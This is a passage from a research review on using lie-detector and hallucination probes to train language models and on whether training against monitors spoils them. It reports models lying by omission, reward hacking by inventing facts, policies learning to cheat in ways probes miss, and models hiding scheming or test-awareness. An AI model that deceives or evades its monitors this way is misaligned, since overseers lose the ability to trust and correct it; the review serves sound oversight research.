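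The probe used in labelling might also have flagged some of these lies. Catching 99% of lies presumably required a cut-off well below 0.999, since a cut-off of 0.999 caught only about 80% of lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. If so, fewer than 14% of responses were deceptive and would have passed the labelling cut-off.

Many of the remaining lies are probably omissions. In one published example, an AI system helping an activist organise a protest against a company is told in its prompt that the company has obtained her personal data through a leak. A 70-billion-parameter policy trained at an 80% detection rate told her that the preparations were going well and left out the leak. The probe scored this response at 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 it gave another policy's truthful response, so no reasonable cut-off would have caught the omission.

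Some of the improvement could still come from the policy withholding answers. The judge put 4.6% of policy responses across all the experiments in its new "ambiguous" category. But its revised instructions still include an example of a polite refusal labelled as truthful, so it may have counted other refusals as honest.

Training doesn't seem to have changed the policies' activations in a way that hid their lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of the finished 8- and 70-billion-parameter policies, which gave the same undetected deception rates within error. But the low rates may depend on limiting how far training can move the policy. The KL target of 0.15 is twice the final value reported for the open model Olmo 3, but more aggressive training runs may go above 0.15.

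### Rejecting flagged responses without review

SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged response a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie, so flagged responses don't need costly reviews. In Cundy and Gleave's example of 120,000 responses, half of them lies, this saves 48,600 of the 54,600 costly labels. The other 6,000 are still needed to train the probe.

The two procedures treat lies identically and differ only on truthful responses that the probe wrongly flags. These responses still earn 1 under SOLiD, but −1 under SOLiD-Defer. If the false positive rate is $f$, the average reward for the truth under SOLiD-Defer is

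$$(1-f) \times 1 + f \times (-1) = 1 - 2f.$$

At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the average reward for a truthful response is 0.994, almost the same as under SOLiD. Even when the cut-off was low enough to catch every lie, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's probe wrongly flagged only 10.3% of truthful responses, which gives an average reward of 0.79. The two procedures therefore gave similar results on DolusChat, with about 10% to 20% undetected deception at detection rates of 90% and above.

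With more false positives, the labels are no longer equivalent. At a false positive rate of 50%, truthful responses get an average reward of 0. If the probe flags both responses in a pair, they get the same reward and the preference label is random. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn in their summary of the work that SOLiD-Defer matches the full procedure only while false positives are rare. Cundy and Gleave had earlier found that one policy became much more deceptive at a detection rate of 95%, and suspected that the reward model was learning about the probe from false positives.

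The follow-up's own test did not show this problem. With a probe trained on a different dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a false positive rate of about 50% at a 99% detection rate, yet SOLiD-Defer led to about as much undetected deception as SOLiD. The rewards partly explain this, since a lie received an average reward of −0.97, still well below the 0 for the truth. If the probe's errors on the two responses in a pair are independent, the labels still favour the truthful one about 69% of the time, compared with 87% under SOLiD.

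False positives may still do harm when deception rates are similar, because a policy may learn to avoid the kinds of honest answer that the probe tends to flag. Cundy and Gleave describe an extreme case in which the probe catches every lie but also flags many truthful responses. The best policy then tells the truth in ways that don't trigger the probe. Its answers would be honest but might be less clear or less useful, and DolusChat can't measure that loss.

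### Detectors trained on other data

Developers may have no labelled lies from the task they are training for. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this case by training probes on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and using the probes to label DolusChat. MASK puts a model under pressure to deny something, for example by making it a company's spokesperson. TrueFalseFacts consists of short true and false statements about the world, such as the false claim that the daisy is the largest flower.

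The table shows false positive rates when the probe caught 90% of the lies in DolusChat. The figures appear to be for the Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the Qwen model with 32 billion. The last column follows from these rates.

| Model | Probe's training data | False positive rate | Needless reviews per 10,000 honest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 30 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 370 |
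| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 1,400 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 190 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 4,300 to 6,700 |

If one response in ten is a lie, there are about 1,100 lies alongside the 10,000 honest responses, and each probe catches 1,000 of the lies. Reviewers using the matched Llama probe would check 1,030 responses, nearly all of them lies. With the TrueFalseFacts probe, they would check 2,400, fewer than half of them lies.

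With Qwen and MASK, they would have to check 5,300 to 7,700 responses, or 48% to 69% of the data. Checking a random 40% of responses, the simple alternative that SOLiD is supposed to improve on, would take only about 4,400 reviews. A lie would then earn 0.8 on average and the truth would earn 1, so there would still be an incentive to be honest, though a weaker one than with SOLiD. Random checks also have no blind spots for a policy to learn.

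The transferred probes made labelling more expensive but did not make the policies much less honest. Undetected deception was about as common as with the matched probe, especially for larger models and at detection rates of 90% and above. This makes sense for standard SOLiD, where reviewers correct the false positives. However, the comparison uses the detection rate on DolusChat, which can't be measured without labelled lies from that dataset. Developers without such labels wouldn't know whether their cut-off caught 90% of the lies or 60%.

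It is unclear why Qwen did so much worse. In the main transfer tests, the researchers added a question asking whether the response was truthful, followed by the answer "Yes", before reading the activations. This made the TrueFalseFacts probe much more accurate for Llama but made probes somewhat less accurate for Qwen. Probes trained on a part of MASK in which models repeat a lie after being challenged also had more false positives than probes trained on a part in which models deny facts from their prompts.

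Other researchers have also had trouble getting lie detectors to transfer. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the trained detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* attributes 70% of the variation in probes' performance to the instructions given to the model when the training data was collected. It recommends choosing a probe for a specific kind of deception instead of looking for a universal one.

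*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* may offer a partial remedy. It restricts probes for Llama-3.1-8B to a few of the main directions in which the model's activations vary. On three unfamiliar datasets, the restricted probes did nearly as well as probes trained on those datasets. Developers would still have to know which directions to keep, and the paper suggests having a language model interpret each direction and choose.

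### Pre-written and self-generated text

A probe can also fail when the task stays the same but a different model writes the responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive responses to the DolusChat prompts. For the deceptive responses, they usually added an instruction to deceive. They then tried each combination of pre-written and self-generated text for training the probe and for fine-tuning.

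| Probe's training text | Fine-tuning text | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written | Pre-written | Lowest for both models |
| Self-generated | Self-generated | Low for the 70B model up to a 90% detection rate |
| Self-generated | Pre-written | Much worse for the 70B model than for the 8B model |
| Pre-written | Self-generated | Highest; more than half of truthful responses for the 8B model at high detection rates |

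The pre-written responses are shorter and follow instructions better, which probably makes it easier for a probe to isolate deception. A probe trained on them may mistake features of a weaker model's writing for signs of lying. If developers fine-tune a model on its own responses, Hollinsworth and colleagues advise them to train the probe on such responses too.

Matching the data does not guarantee honesty. The 8-billion-parameter model was more deceptive after fine-tuning on self-generated text, regardless of the probe used, while differences for the 70-billion-parameter model were mostly within noise. A larger model offered little protection when both stages used self-generated text and the probe caught about 60% of lies, as the smaller model responded deceptively to 84% of prompts and the larger to 78%.

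In the self-generated text, the probe also missed most lies from models that had not been told to deceive. It flagged only 9% of these lies for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion one. When ranking such a lie against a truthful response to the same prompt, it was right 53% to 72% of the time, compared with at least 90% for instructed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues reply that the missed lies were subtle, and that several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. Some may therefore be labelling mistakes. Even so, these results are a serious concern for SOLiD, because lies in real preference data would mostly be uninstructed, and a 99% detection rate on instructed lies is little evidence that the probe would catch them.

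The favourable trend with size may also depend on how a model came to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four kinds of detector on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models when prompts made the models lie. They then trained 13 models to deny hidden behaviours or beliefs that the models mentioned in their written reasoning. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one activation probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for another. This measure averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

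SOLiD partly avoids this problem because its probe uses the starting model's activations on every response, and that model has not gone through the training that might teach it to lie. The problem could return if developers trained a model in several rounds and used the model from each round to label data for the next.

### Limits of the experiments

Every lie in DolusChat is visible from the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether SOLiD works for lies about hidden information. Hollinsworth and colleagues also did not test reasoning models. These models' written reasoning could give a monitor more evidence, but its length might make deception harder to find.

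All the training used preference labels, which are becoming a smaller part of post-training as developers use more rewards from automatic checks, such as tests for code. In separate experiments, the same research group put a probe's score directly into the reward.

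## Rewarding a model with probes that read a frozen network

A probe can also set part of the reward, instead of only selecting which responses a careful labeller reviews. Every response then gets a graded score, which gives the policy more information about which responses the probe scores highly. Most of the probes in this section read a frozen network, meaning one that training leaves unchanged.

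### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A reward model is usually a language model too, so a probe can read its activations while it scores a response. If $R(t)$ is the ordinary reward for a prompt and response $t$, and $S(t)$ is the probe's sycophancy score, the new reward is

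$$\hat{R}(t) = R(t) - \lambda \, S(t).$$

$S$ is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. Papadatos and Freedman chose $\lambda$ so that the sycophancy term varied three-quarters as much as the ordinary reward across responses to the same prompt. Suppose this gives $\lambda = 0.375$. Flattering feedback on a poem, with $R = 1.5$ and $S = 2$, then scores 0.75. Blunter feedback, with $R = 1.0$ and $S = -1$, scores about 1.38, so the penalty reverses their ranking.

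The probe learned from about 400 examples. Survey questions alone would have taught it to treat all agreement as sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with a right answer and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong.

They had OpenChat-3.5, an open chat model, write up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, rather than training a policy. They measured sycophancy by whether feedback on a poem became more positive when the user claimed to like it and less positive when the user claimed to dislike it. With UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, choosing from more responses by the ordinary reward made the feedback more sycophantic, while choosing by the new reward made it less so. With the smaller Starling-RM, the ordinary reward already reduced sycophancy, and the new reward reduced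 it further.

Picking the best of 32 responses makes any response at most 32 times as likely, so this was a mild test of whether a probe withstands optimisation. It is also weak evidence about honesty, since feedback on a poem has no right answer. The probe's training examples about poems contrasted sycophantic feedback with neutral feedback, so the penalty may partly have favoured blandness.

### Teaching a model to correct its own claims

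Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, made probes the main source of reward in full reinforcement learning. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers. Each answer goes through four steps:

1. A probe marks the checkable claims.
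2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. In a separate context, the policy decides whether to maintain, retract or correct a flagged claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. A third probe scores the continuation if it is a correction, and a fourth if it is a retraction.

In a typical retraction, the policy cites a paper, then writes that it isn't familiar with the paper and that the reader should check the citation. During training, all four probes read activations that a frozen copy of the original Gemma computes from the text.

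The signal is only partly internal, because the probes learned from outside labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with web searches. It found support for 65% and rated 23% as false, while the rest remained unsettled. It also graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims. Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the false claims it was asked to reconsider, and only 15% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions.

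Since retracting is easier than correcting, rewarding both equally could have taught the policy to retract everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore made retractions worth less. Let $c$ be the probability, according to the probe, that a correction fixes the claim, and $r$ the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing. Leaving out some upper and lower limits, the rewards are

$$c \quad \text{for a correction, and} \quad 0.65\,(r - \mu) \quad \text{for a retraction,}$$

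where $\mu$ starts at zero and rises while retractions make up more than 40% of the usable responses. If $r$ is 0.9 and $\mu$ is zero, a retraction earns 0.59, so a correction earns more only if it is at least 59% likely to succeed. If $\mu$ rises to 0.3, that threshold falls to 39%. The frozen Gemma also checks that the continuation is readable and specific. Vague text earns nothing, and unreadable text earns a small penalty.

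The adjustment seems to have been necessary. At step 60, the policy correctly retracted 50% of the false claims the probes flagged, up from 13% before training, but it fixed only 3%, down from 4%. By the end of training, at step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed about 17%.

### What makes up the 58% reduction

Prasad and colleagues report that the trained policy produces 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma when the probes keep running while the policy answers. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 continuations. A majority vote chooses between retraction and correction, and the probes then pick the best continuation of the chosen kind. The table gives averages over three training runs, calculated from the paper's full results on 999 test prompts.

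| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With continuations inserted into the answer | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting the claims they resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the 10% reduction is a change in what the model writes without help. About 25% of its claims are still false, down from 28% before training. This improvement is a side effect, because the reward applied only to the continuations, not to the answers.

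The largest part of the reduction in false claims comes from inserting corrections and retractions while the model is still writing. This makes later claims less likely to build on an earlier mistake, and the model may become more careful once its text contains corrections. Much of this requires no training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article with the same title as the paper, puts the effect of inserting the untrained model's own continuations at 24.9%. Including the claims it resolved, the untrained Gemma with probes made about 31% fewer false claims. Training and choosing among 32 continuations account for the other 27 points, but the choice adds only one or two of them.

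The final 13% is a net figure that includes disputed true claims as new errors. On average, the continuations resolved 3.1 false claims per answer and disputed 0.9 true ones. A resolved claim stays in the answer, followed by its correction or retraction.

With continuations inserted, 85% of the claims that the probes flagged were false (precision), and the probes flagged 56% of all false claims (recall). Without insertion, precision was 88% and recall 61%. Of the false claims that the probes caught with insertion, the policy correctly replaced 22%, correctly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. So out of 100 false claims, the policy correctly replaced about 12, correctly retracted 20 and mishandled 24, and the probes missed 44.

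### Costs and side effects

The probes made the reward much cheaper to compute. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 training steps using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 in search fees, while their own reward system cost $3,818, about 90 times less. But this excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Those labels would have cost about $58,000, assuming the same price per search and one search for each batch of ten claims and for each graded continuation. With the labels included, the saving would be closer to sixfold for a single training run, and greater if developers reused the probes.

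On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored within 1 percentage point of the original. The exception was MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error probably didn't cause the drop. However, the cause may be the format of the model's answers rather than a loss of knowledge. The same testing software gave the original Gemma 23.3% on a maths benchmark where Google reports 83.8%, so the software probably misread many answers.

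Inserted text occasionally disrupted an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model first made a correction that the grader accepted. It later wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way.

### Did the model just claim less?

On its own, the trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, almost the same as the original model's 63.6, but 1.8 fewer of them were false. The improvement therefore did not come from shorter or emptier answers. Gemini also compared the two models' answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, and preferred the trained model's in 50.9% of pairs. The claim counts don't separate claims that Gemini confirmed from claims it couldn't settle, so the trained model could still have withheld checkable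 claims and looked more accurate by making claims that are harder to check.

With continuations inserted, the number of claims fell to 59.1. But the number of false claims fell by more, so this too was mostly a real gain in accuracy.

In its continuations, the policy retracted more claims than it fixed, and some fixes are close to retractions. In one of the published examples, chosen at random, the policy had cited an invented 2010 study on cancer metabolism. It then said the study did not exist and described the field in general terms, and Gemini graded this as a fix. Admitting that a claim was unfounded is still more honest than leaving it in place.

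Training also stopped the policy from defending true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. It maintained about 37% of these claims before training and almost none afterwards. This follows from the reward, which gives nothing for maintaining a claim. The two reward probes were also trained only on responses to false claims, so they had no examples of true claims being wrongly corrected or retracted.

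When a policy disputes nearly everything that a probe flags, its retractions are weaker evidence of what the model represents as true, because "I'm not familiar with that" partly reflects the flag rather than the model's own uncertainty. In another published example, the policy described *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known Supreme Court tax case, with invented details about the people involved. Its retraction went too far and suggested that the case did not exist. Rewarding the policy for correctly maintaining true claims would make its decision to retract or maintain a claim more informative.

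### Probe scores against the model's own grades

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's activations contain information that its written judgements leave out. The untrained model wrote 256 continuations for each flagged claim. One method used the probes to pick a continuation, and the other had Gemma itself pick one by grading them from 1 to 10. Both methods used the same majority vote to choose between correcting and retracting, and differed only in how they ranked continuations of the chosen kind.

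| Selection method | False claims fixed | False claims correctly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuation, no selection | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Best of 256 by Gemma's written grade | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Best of 256 by probe score | 14% | 20% | 34% |

The percentages are shares of the false claims that the probes had caught. The paper describes the probes' lead as nearly 15 percentage points, though its full results give about 13.

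Gemma often wrote a good correction among the 256, but its written grades rarely identified it. A small classifier reading Gemma's activations found such corrections more than twice as often as the grades did. So the information needed to rank the corrections was in the activations, or at least in the text they represent, even though Gemma's grades rarely reflected it.

That last possibility limits the conclusion. The probes had learned from more than 600,000 graded continuations, while Gemma graded without that training. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a model judges answers better after training on reference answers. A written grade from 1 to 10 is also a cruder measure than a token probability such as P(True). A stronger test would be to train a classifier with the same labels on the text alone, or on a different model's activations. If that classifier ranked the continuations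 equally well, the result would show that good corrections are recognisable, but not that Gemma had private knowledge of them.

Two other experiments suggest that the probe scores were a better training signal than the alternatives. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's written grades as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more than before. They did not repeat this with the final method. They also fine-tuned Gemma directly on graded continuations from the probes' training data, apparently only the successful ones. With the probes running, the fine-tuned model made 39% fewer false claims than the original, compared with about 57% fewer for the policy trained by reinforcement learning and given one attempt per claim. Without the probes, the fine-tuned model made as many false claims as the original. This was a single run, but it indicates that access to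 Gemini's labels alone does not explain the result.

Goodfire suggests several reasons a model might fail to use such information. It may not treat a request as a call for accurate recall, since many tasks, such as writing fiction, require invention. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that produce the text. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

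### Did the policy learn to fool the probes?

Goodfire's main protection against evasion was to run the probes on a frozen copy of the model, so that training did not reward the policy for changing its own activations. To check whether those activations had changed anyway, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained policy and used them to choose among 32 continuations. The policy resolved 55% of the false claims that the probes had caught, the same share as when the probes read the original Gemma.

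The detection probes also kept working, catching about 61% of false claims in the trained model's answers, compared with about 62% in the original model's. Developers could therefore keep using all four probes after training without running a second network. Goodfire calls this result encouraging but "only a first data point".

These tests rule out one kind of failure, but the policy could still have learned to write text that the reward probes overrate whichever network they read. The best evidence against this is that Gemini's grades improved along with the reward during training. However, Gemini had also graded the examples that the probes learned from, using the same instructions and search tools. If it systematically accepted a certain kind of bad correction, the probes could have learned to reward that error, and the evaluation would have missed it. Prasad and colleagues checked more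 than 500 random examples from the labelling system by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. Grades from an unrelated model or from people would be a better test.

Another limitation is that training lasted only 360 steps, although each step used 32,768 continuations, which gave the policy nearly 12 million chances to find text that the probes overrate. The share of claims it fixed was still rising at the end, so longer training might have brought further gains or the first signs of evasion. The KL penalty offered only partial protection, because the current policy replaced the reference model every 192 steps. Prasad and colleagues accept that a policy might learn to evade the probes with more optimisation.

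A smaller experiment also found that a probe stayed accurate after training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and used a toxicity probe to choose the preferred and rejected replies for DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.977 on the trained model. Using a text classifier in place of the probe reduced toxic replies further, to 11%, but left two other toxicity probes less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.866 instead of 0.938.

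Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe labels creates an incentive to preserve what the probe detects. This is doubtful, because DPO trains on the text of the replies and the model never receives the probe's readings in either case. With one training run per method and 100 test prompts, the difference could be noise.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen network and probe as a filter. The probe learns to recognise reasoning steps that a model writes after it could already give the right answer. During GRPO, an automatic checker rewards correct answers, and the filter either keeps that reward or sets it to zero. Unlike the scores in *Features as Rewards*, the filter can't give a wrong answer any reward, though a policy could still learn to get more of its reasoning past the filter.

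### What changes when the probe reads the live network

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran probes on the network being trained, which they consider more realistic for large training runs. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B to write biographies, using a reward that favoured both accuracy and the number of facts. The model learned to add many false facts, because the extra detail raised the reward more than the inaccuracy lowered it.

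Penalising responses that a probe flagged did not reduce hallucinations. The probe had caught 68% of them in its training data, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. A more careful design reduced hallucination by 9 percentage points, while using a strong language model to judge the text instead reduced it by 86 points.

The frozen copy alone can't explain the contrast with Gemma. Goodfire trained its probes on a very large set of Gemma's own answers, while the biography probe was trained on other kinds of data. Goodfire's reward also didn't reward the policy for inventing facts. The policy in the biography experiment had a constant incentive to invent them, and its new hallucinations may have been unlike anything in the probe's training data.

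A coding experiment by Wong and colleagues helps separate these causes by measuring how much of a policy's success against the probe came from its text and how much from changes in its activations. The policies first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed when reading the original network's activations. Their own activations shifted later, once cheating was common. An ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause this shift, even though training never directly adjusted the network to lower the probe's score.

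Goodfire argues that its policy couldn't learn to hide from the probes because the training updates do not pass through them. The coding results suggest that this separation is not enough when the probe reads the network being trained, and that Goodfire's frozen copy was the more important safeguard. But a frozen copy would have prevented only the later shift in activations. When Wong and colleagues removed flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, some policies still learned to cheat through their text, even though the activations stayed stable.

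## Whether internal signals should be used for training or kept for monitoring

Developers could use the same probe to train a model and to check the finished model, but the training may make the probe unreliable for checking. Researchers disagree about whether to take that risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in 2025 that developers should never train a model on the techniques they use to examine its inner workings, which he called "The Most Forbidden Technique". *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, defends research on such training without taking a position on whether developers should use it. Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a different design deserves study (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026).

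### What a developer loses by training on a monitor

Byrnes quotes Mowshowitz's warning that anyone who trains on such a technique is "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the same argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising the bad thoughts a detector finds favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to find.

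Researchers keep test questions out of a model's training data for a similar reason, since a high score on questions the model has already practised is weak evidence of ability. An invented example shows how much evidence a developer could lose by training against a detector. Suppose 20% of the models a company trains are deceptive, and a detector run on each finished model flags 90% of the deceptive ones. Training against the detector halves the share of deceptive models, but the detector then flags only 10% of those that remain. It wrongly flags 5% of honest models both before and after this training.

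| Detector used for the final check | Deceptive before the check | Deceptive models flagged | Deceptive among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 20% | 90% | 2.6% |
| Used in training | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| A second detector that still works | 10% | 70% | 3.4% |
| A second detector with similar blind spots | 10% | 20% | 8.6% |

The training made deception rarer, but a model that passes the check is now almost four times as likely to be deceptive. To bring that likelihood back to 2.6% with the weakened detector, the training would have to reduce the share of deceptive models to about 2.7%. Keeping the detector out of training also has a drawback, because the company must do something about the 22% of models that the detector flags. The company can start again with a fresh training run without weakening the check, but if it keeps adjusting the training until the detector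 stops flagging anything, the detector gradually becomes a training signal.

The company in the example also couldn't tell from the detector alone which row it was in. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this problem for scheming, in which an AI hides that its goals differ from its developer's. A model trained against scheming may have stopped or become better at it, and OpenAI asks how to tell which happened. Cundy and Gleave could tell the difference because their prompts contained the facts needed to check the model's answers, but developers seldom have those facts for real conversations.

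A detector spoiled by training may also be hard to replace. One person replying to Nanda points out that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations, while a developer who trains on activations has no further fallback. Nanda answers, "Interpretability is not a single technique that breaks or not". If simple probes fail, more complex probes or language models trained to answer questions about activations might still work.

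### Why avoiding internal signals is not automatically safer

All training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want. Nanda writes that, by current convention, training on behaviour is acceptable, training on written reasoning is not, and few people bother training on internals. He sees no fundamental reason to treat behaviour and internals differently and thinks researchers should settle the question with experiments.

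The alternative to an internal signal is often a worse reward. For example, training Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant for user satisfaction made it far more likely to claim features that a product lacked. A company that keeps its probes for monitoring may still train on such rewards. It would then have a better chance of noticing false claims, but its model would make more of them.

Labels based only on behaviour can also fail to distinguish a model that is honest for good reasons from one that is honest only when it recognises a test, because both can give the same answers. Nanda thinks a model's internals may make it easier to specify the difference, with questions such as "Did it do something for the right reasons?" But a probe for motives needs examples with known motives, which are harder to collect than examples of true and false statements.

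Nanda also argues that training doesn't always push a model to defeat a probe, because "gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance". If the model can do well only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, defeating the probe only has to be harder than learning the intended behaviour. This may be one reason the probes in *Features as Rewards* held up better than the one in Wong and colleagues' biography experiment, where the reward favoured inventing facts.

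Goodfire has made this kind of training part of its strategy, which it calls intentional design. It wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example, and compares current methods to driving with a steering wheel that "isn't properly connected". Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

Nanda also doubts that developers would lose much by training on today's detectors, writing, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." This is a reason to expect little loss if training spoils them, but also a reason not to rely on them as rewards.

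### Designs that put less pressure on the network

The effect on a network depends on how the probe's score is used in training. Adding the score to the loss and backpropagating it through the network puts the most pressure on the network, because training can then change the activations directly to lower the score. If the score is only part of a reward, the policy learns which responses scored well, but not which changes to its activations would have improved the score. If the score only influences preference labels, as in SOLiD, the policy never receives it.

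Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps. If the probe stays fixed while the network changes, Nanda expects that researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. But if each new probe becomes part of the training, the model may end up with activations that no such probe can read. One respondent disagrees, arguing that if a model's activations have changed in a way that a new probe can follow, the next change will probably be of the same kind. Nanda answers that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". Neither cites an experiment comparing the two approaches.

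Byrnes looks for a design in which the reward can't change what the probe reads, and uses the human brain as an example. In this account, people learn beliefs by predicting what will happen, and learn desires from rewards. Believing that a distant friend is suffering can feel bad, so the brain's reward system responds to beliefs, but the bad feeling doesn't directly change the belief. In a language model, the same weights hold whatever corresponds to beliefs and desires, so a reward can change both. For this reason, Byrnes calls the straightforward version of rewarding a language model based on a probe "almost definitely a very bad idea".

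Running the probe on a frozen copy, as Goodfire did, achieves a similar separation. It also shares a weakness that Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote. If a model tries a form of deception that doesn't trigger the probe, the reward will make that form more common. Wong and colleagues saw something like this when policies learned to cheat through their text while their activations stayed stable. SOLiD's labels also didn't prevent such deception when the probe missed too many lies. These designs may therefore preserve a developer's ability to build a new probe without making the model honest.

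A reply to Byrnes suggests limiting reward updates to the parameters responsible for a model's desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or whether a developer could create them without making the model less capable.

### What developers use internal signals for

OpenAI and Anthropic already use internal signals to check their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring. The layers above are a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to what the system finds. The company also discusses how to monitor agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion", so it recognises the risk that critics of training on monitors describe.

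Anthropic used activations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions helped reveal cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings. An audit of written reasoning alone would probably have missed these cases.

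Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. If such monitors still need this work, Nanda's doubts about their reliability still have some merit. But OpenAI already includes probes in its monitoring, so spoiling them would weaken monitoring that is already in use, even if the probes miss a lot.

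A company that uses a signal for monitoring may also train on it. Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is interested in training on internals but would be "very surprised" to see it in frontier training soon, though this is his forecast rather than a statement of company policy.

### Does a second detector stay independent?

In the table's last two rows, a second detector that flags 70% of deceptive models makes up for most of the damage to the first, while one that has acquired similar blind spots adds little.

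The available evidence is mildly encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues got about the same results with new probes as with the original one, and Wehner and Fritz found that two toxicity probes kept out of training remained accurate. But in both studies the probe affected training only through labels, and the training was fairly limited, so the results are weak evidence about long runs in which a probe reads the live network.

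Detectors can also share weaknesses before any training starts. Two probes fitted to the same examples of lying will tend to make the same mistakes. The text descriptions of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may be more independent, because their training doesn't use deception labels. But they still depend on the same activations, so they would probably fail too if a model no longer represented its lie in a readable form.

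A convincing experiment would train a model against one detector until that detector starts to fail, then test several others on lies that researchers can check against known facts. If the others still caught most of the lies, critics would have less reason to think that training against one interpretability tool makes the rest unreliable. If the others failed too, Nanda's hope of switching to another tool would seem much less realistic. Good results would be weak evidence for either side if the first detector never started to fail.

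Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for written reasoning that is informative about its own output, as measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward needs no labels or monitor. Training with it improved monitoring of models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. In models without such damage, the training also made probes better at predicting unsafe responses. These results are about written reasoning, and activations that have become unreadable may be harder to restore.

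### Does research make careless use likelier?

Nanda expects that adding internals to frontier training would be difficult enough to require large benefits and strong support within a company. One respondent estimates that the changes would take a few days. Nanda concedes that putting a probe's score in the reward would be only "fairly annoying", and later notes that a reward model is much like a probe on a network's last layer. That similarity shows that the engineering is feasible, but it is weak evidence that training on probes is safe, because a reward model normally reads a separate network and so resembles a frozen signal more than a probe on the policy. The low cost of the probes in *Features as Rewards* also suggests that companies could have a financial reason to try training on them.

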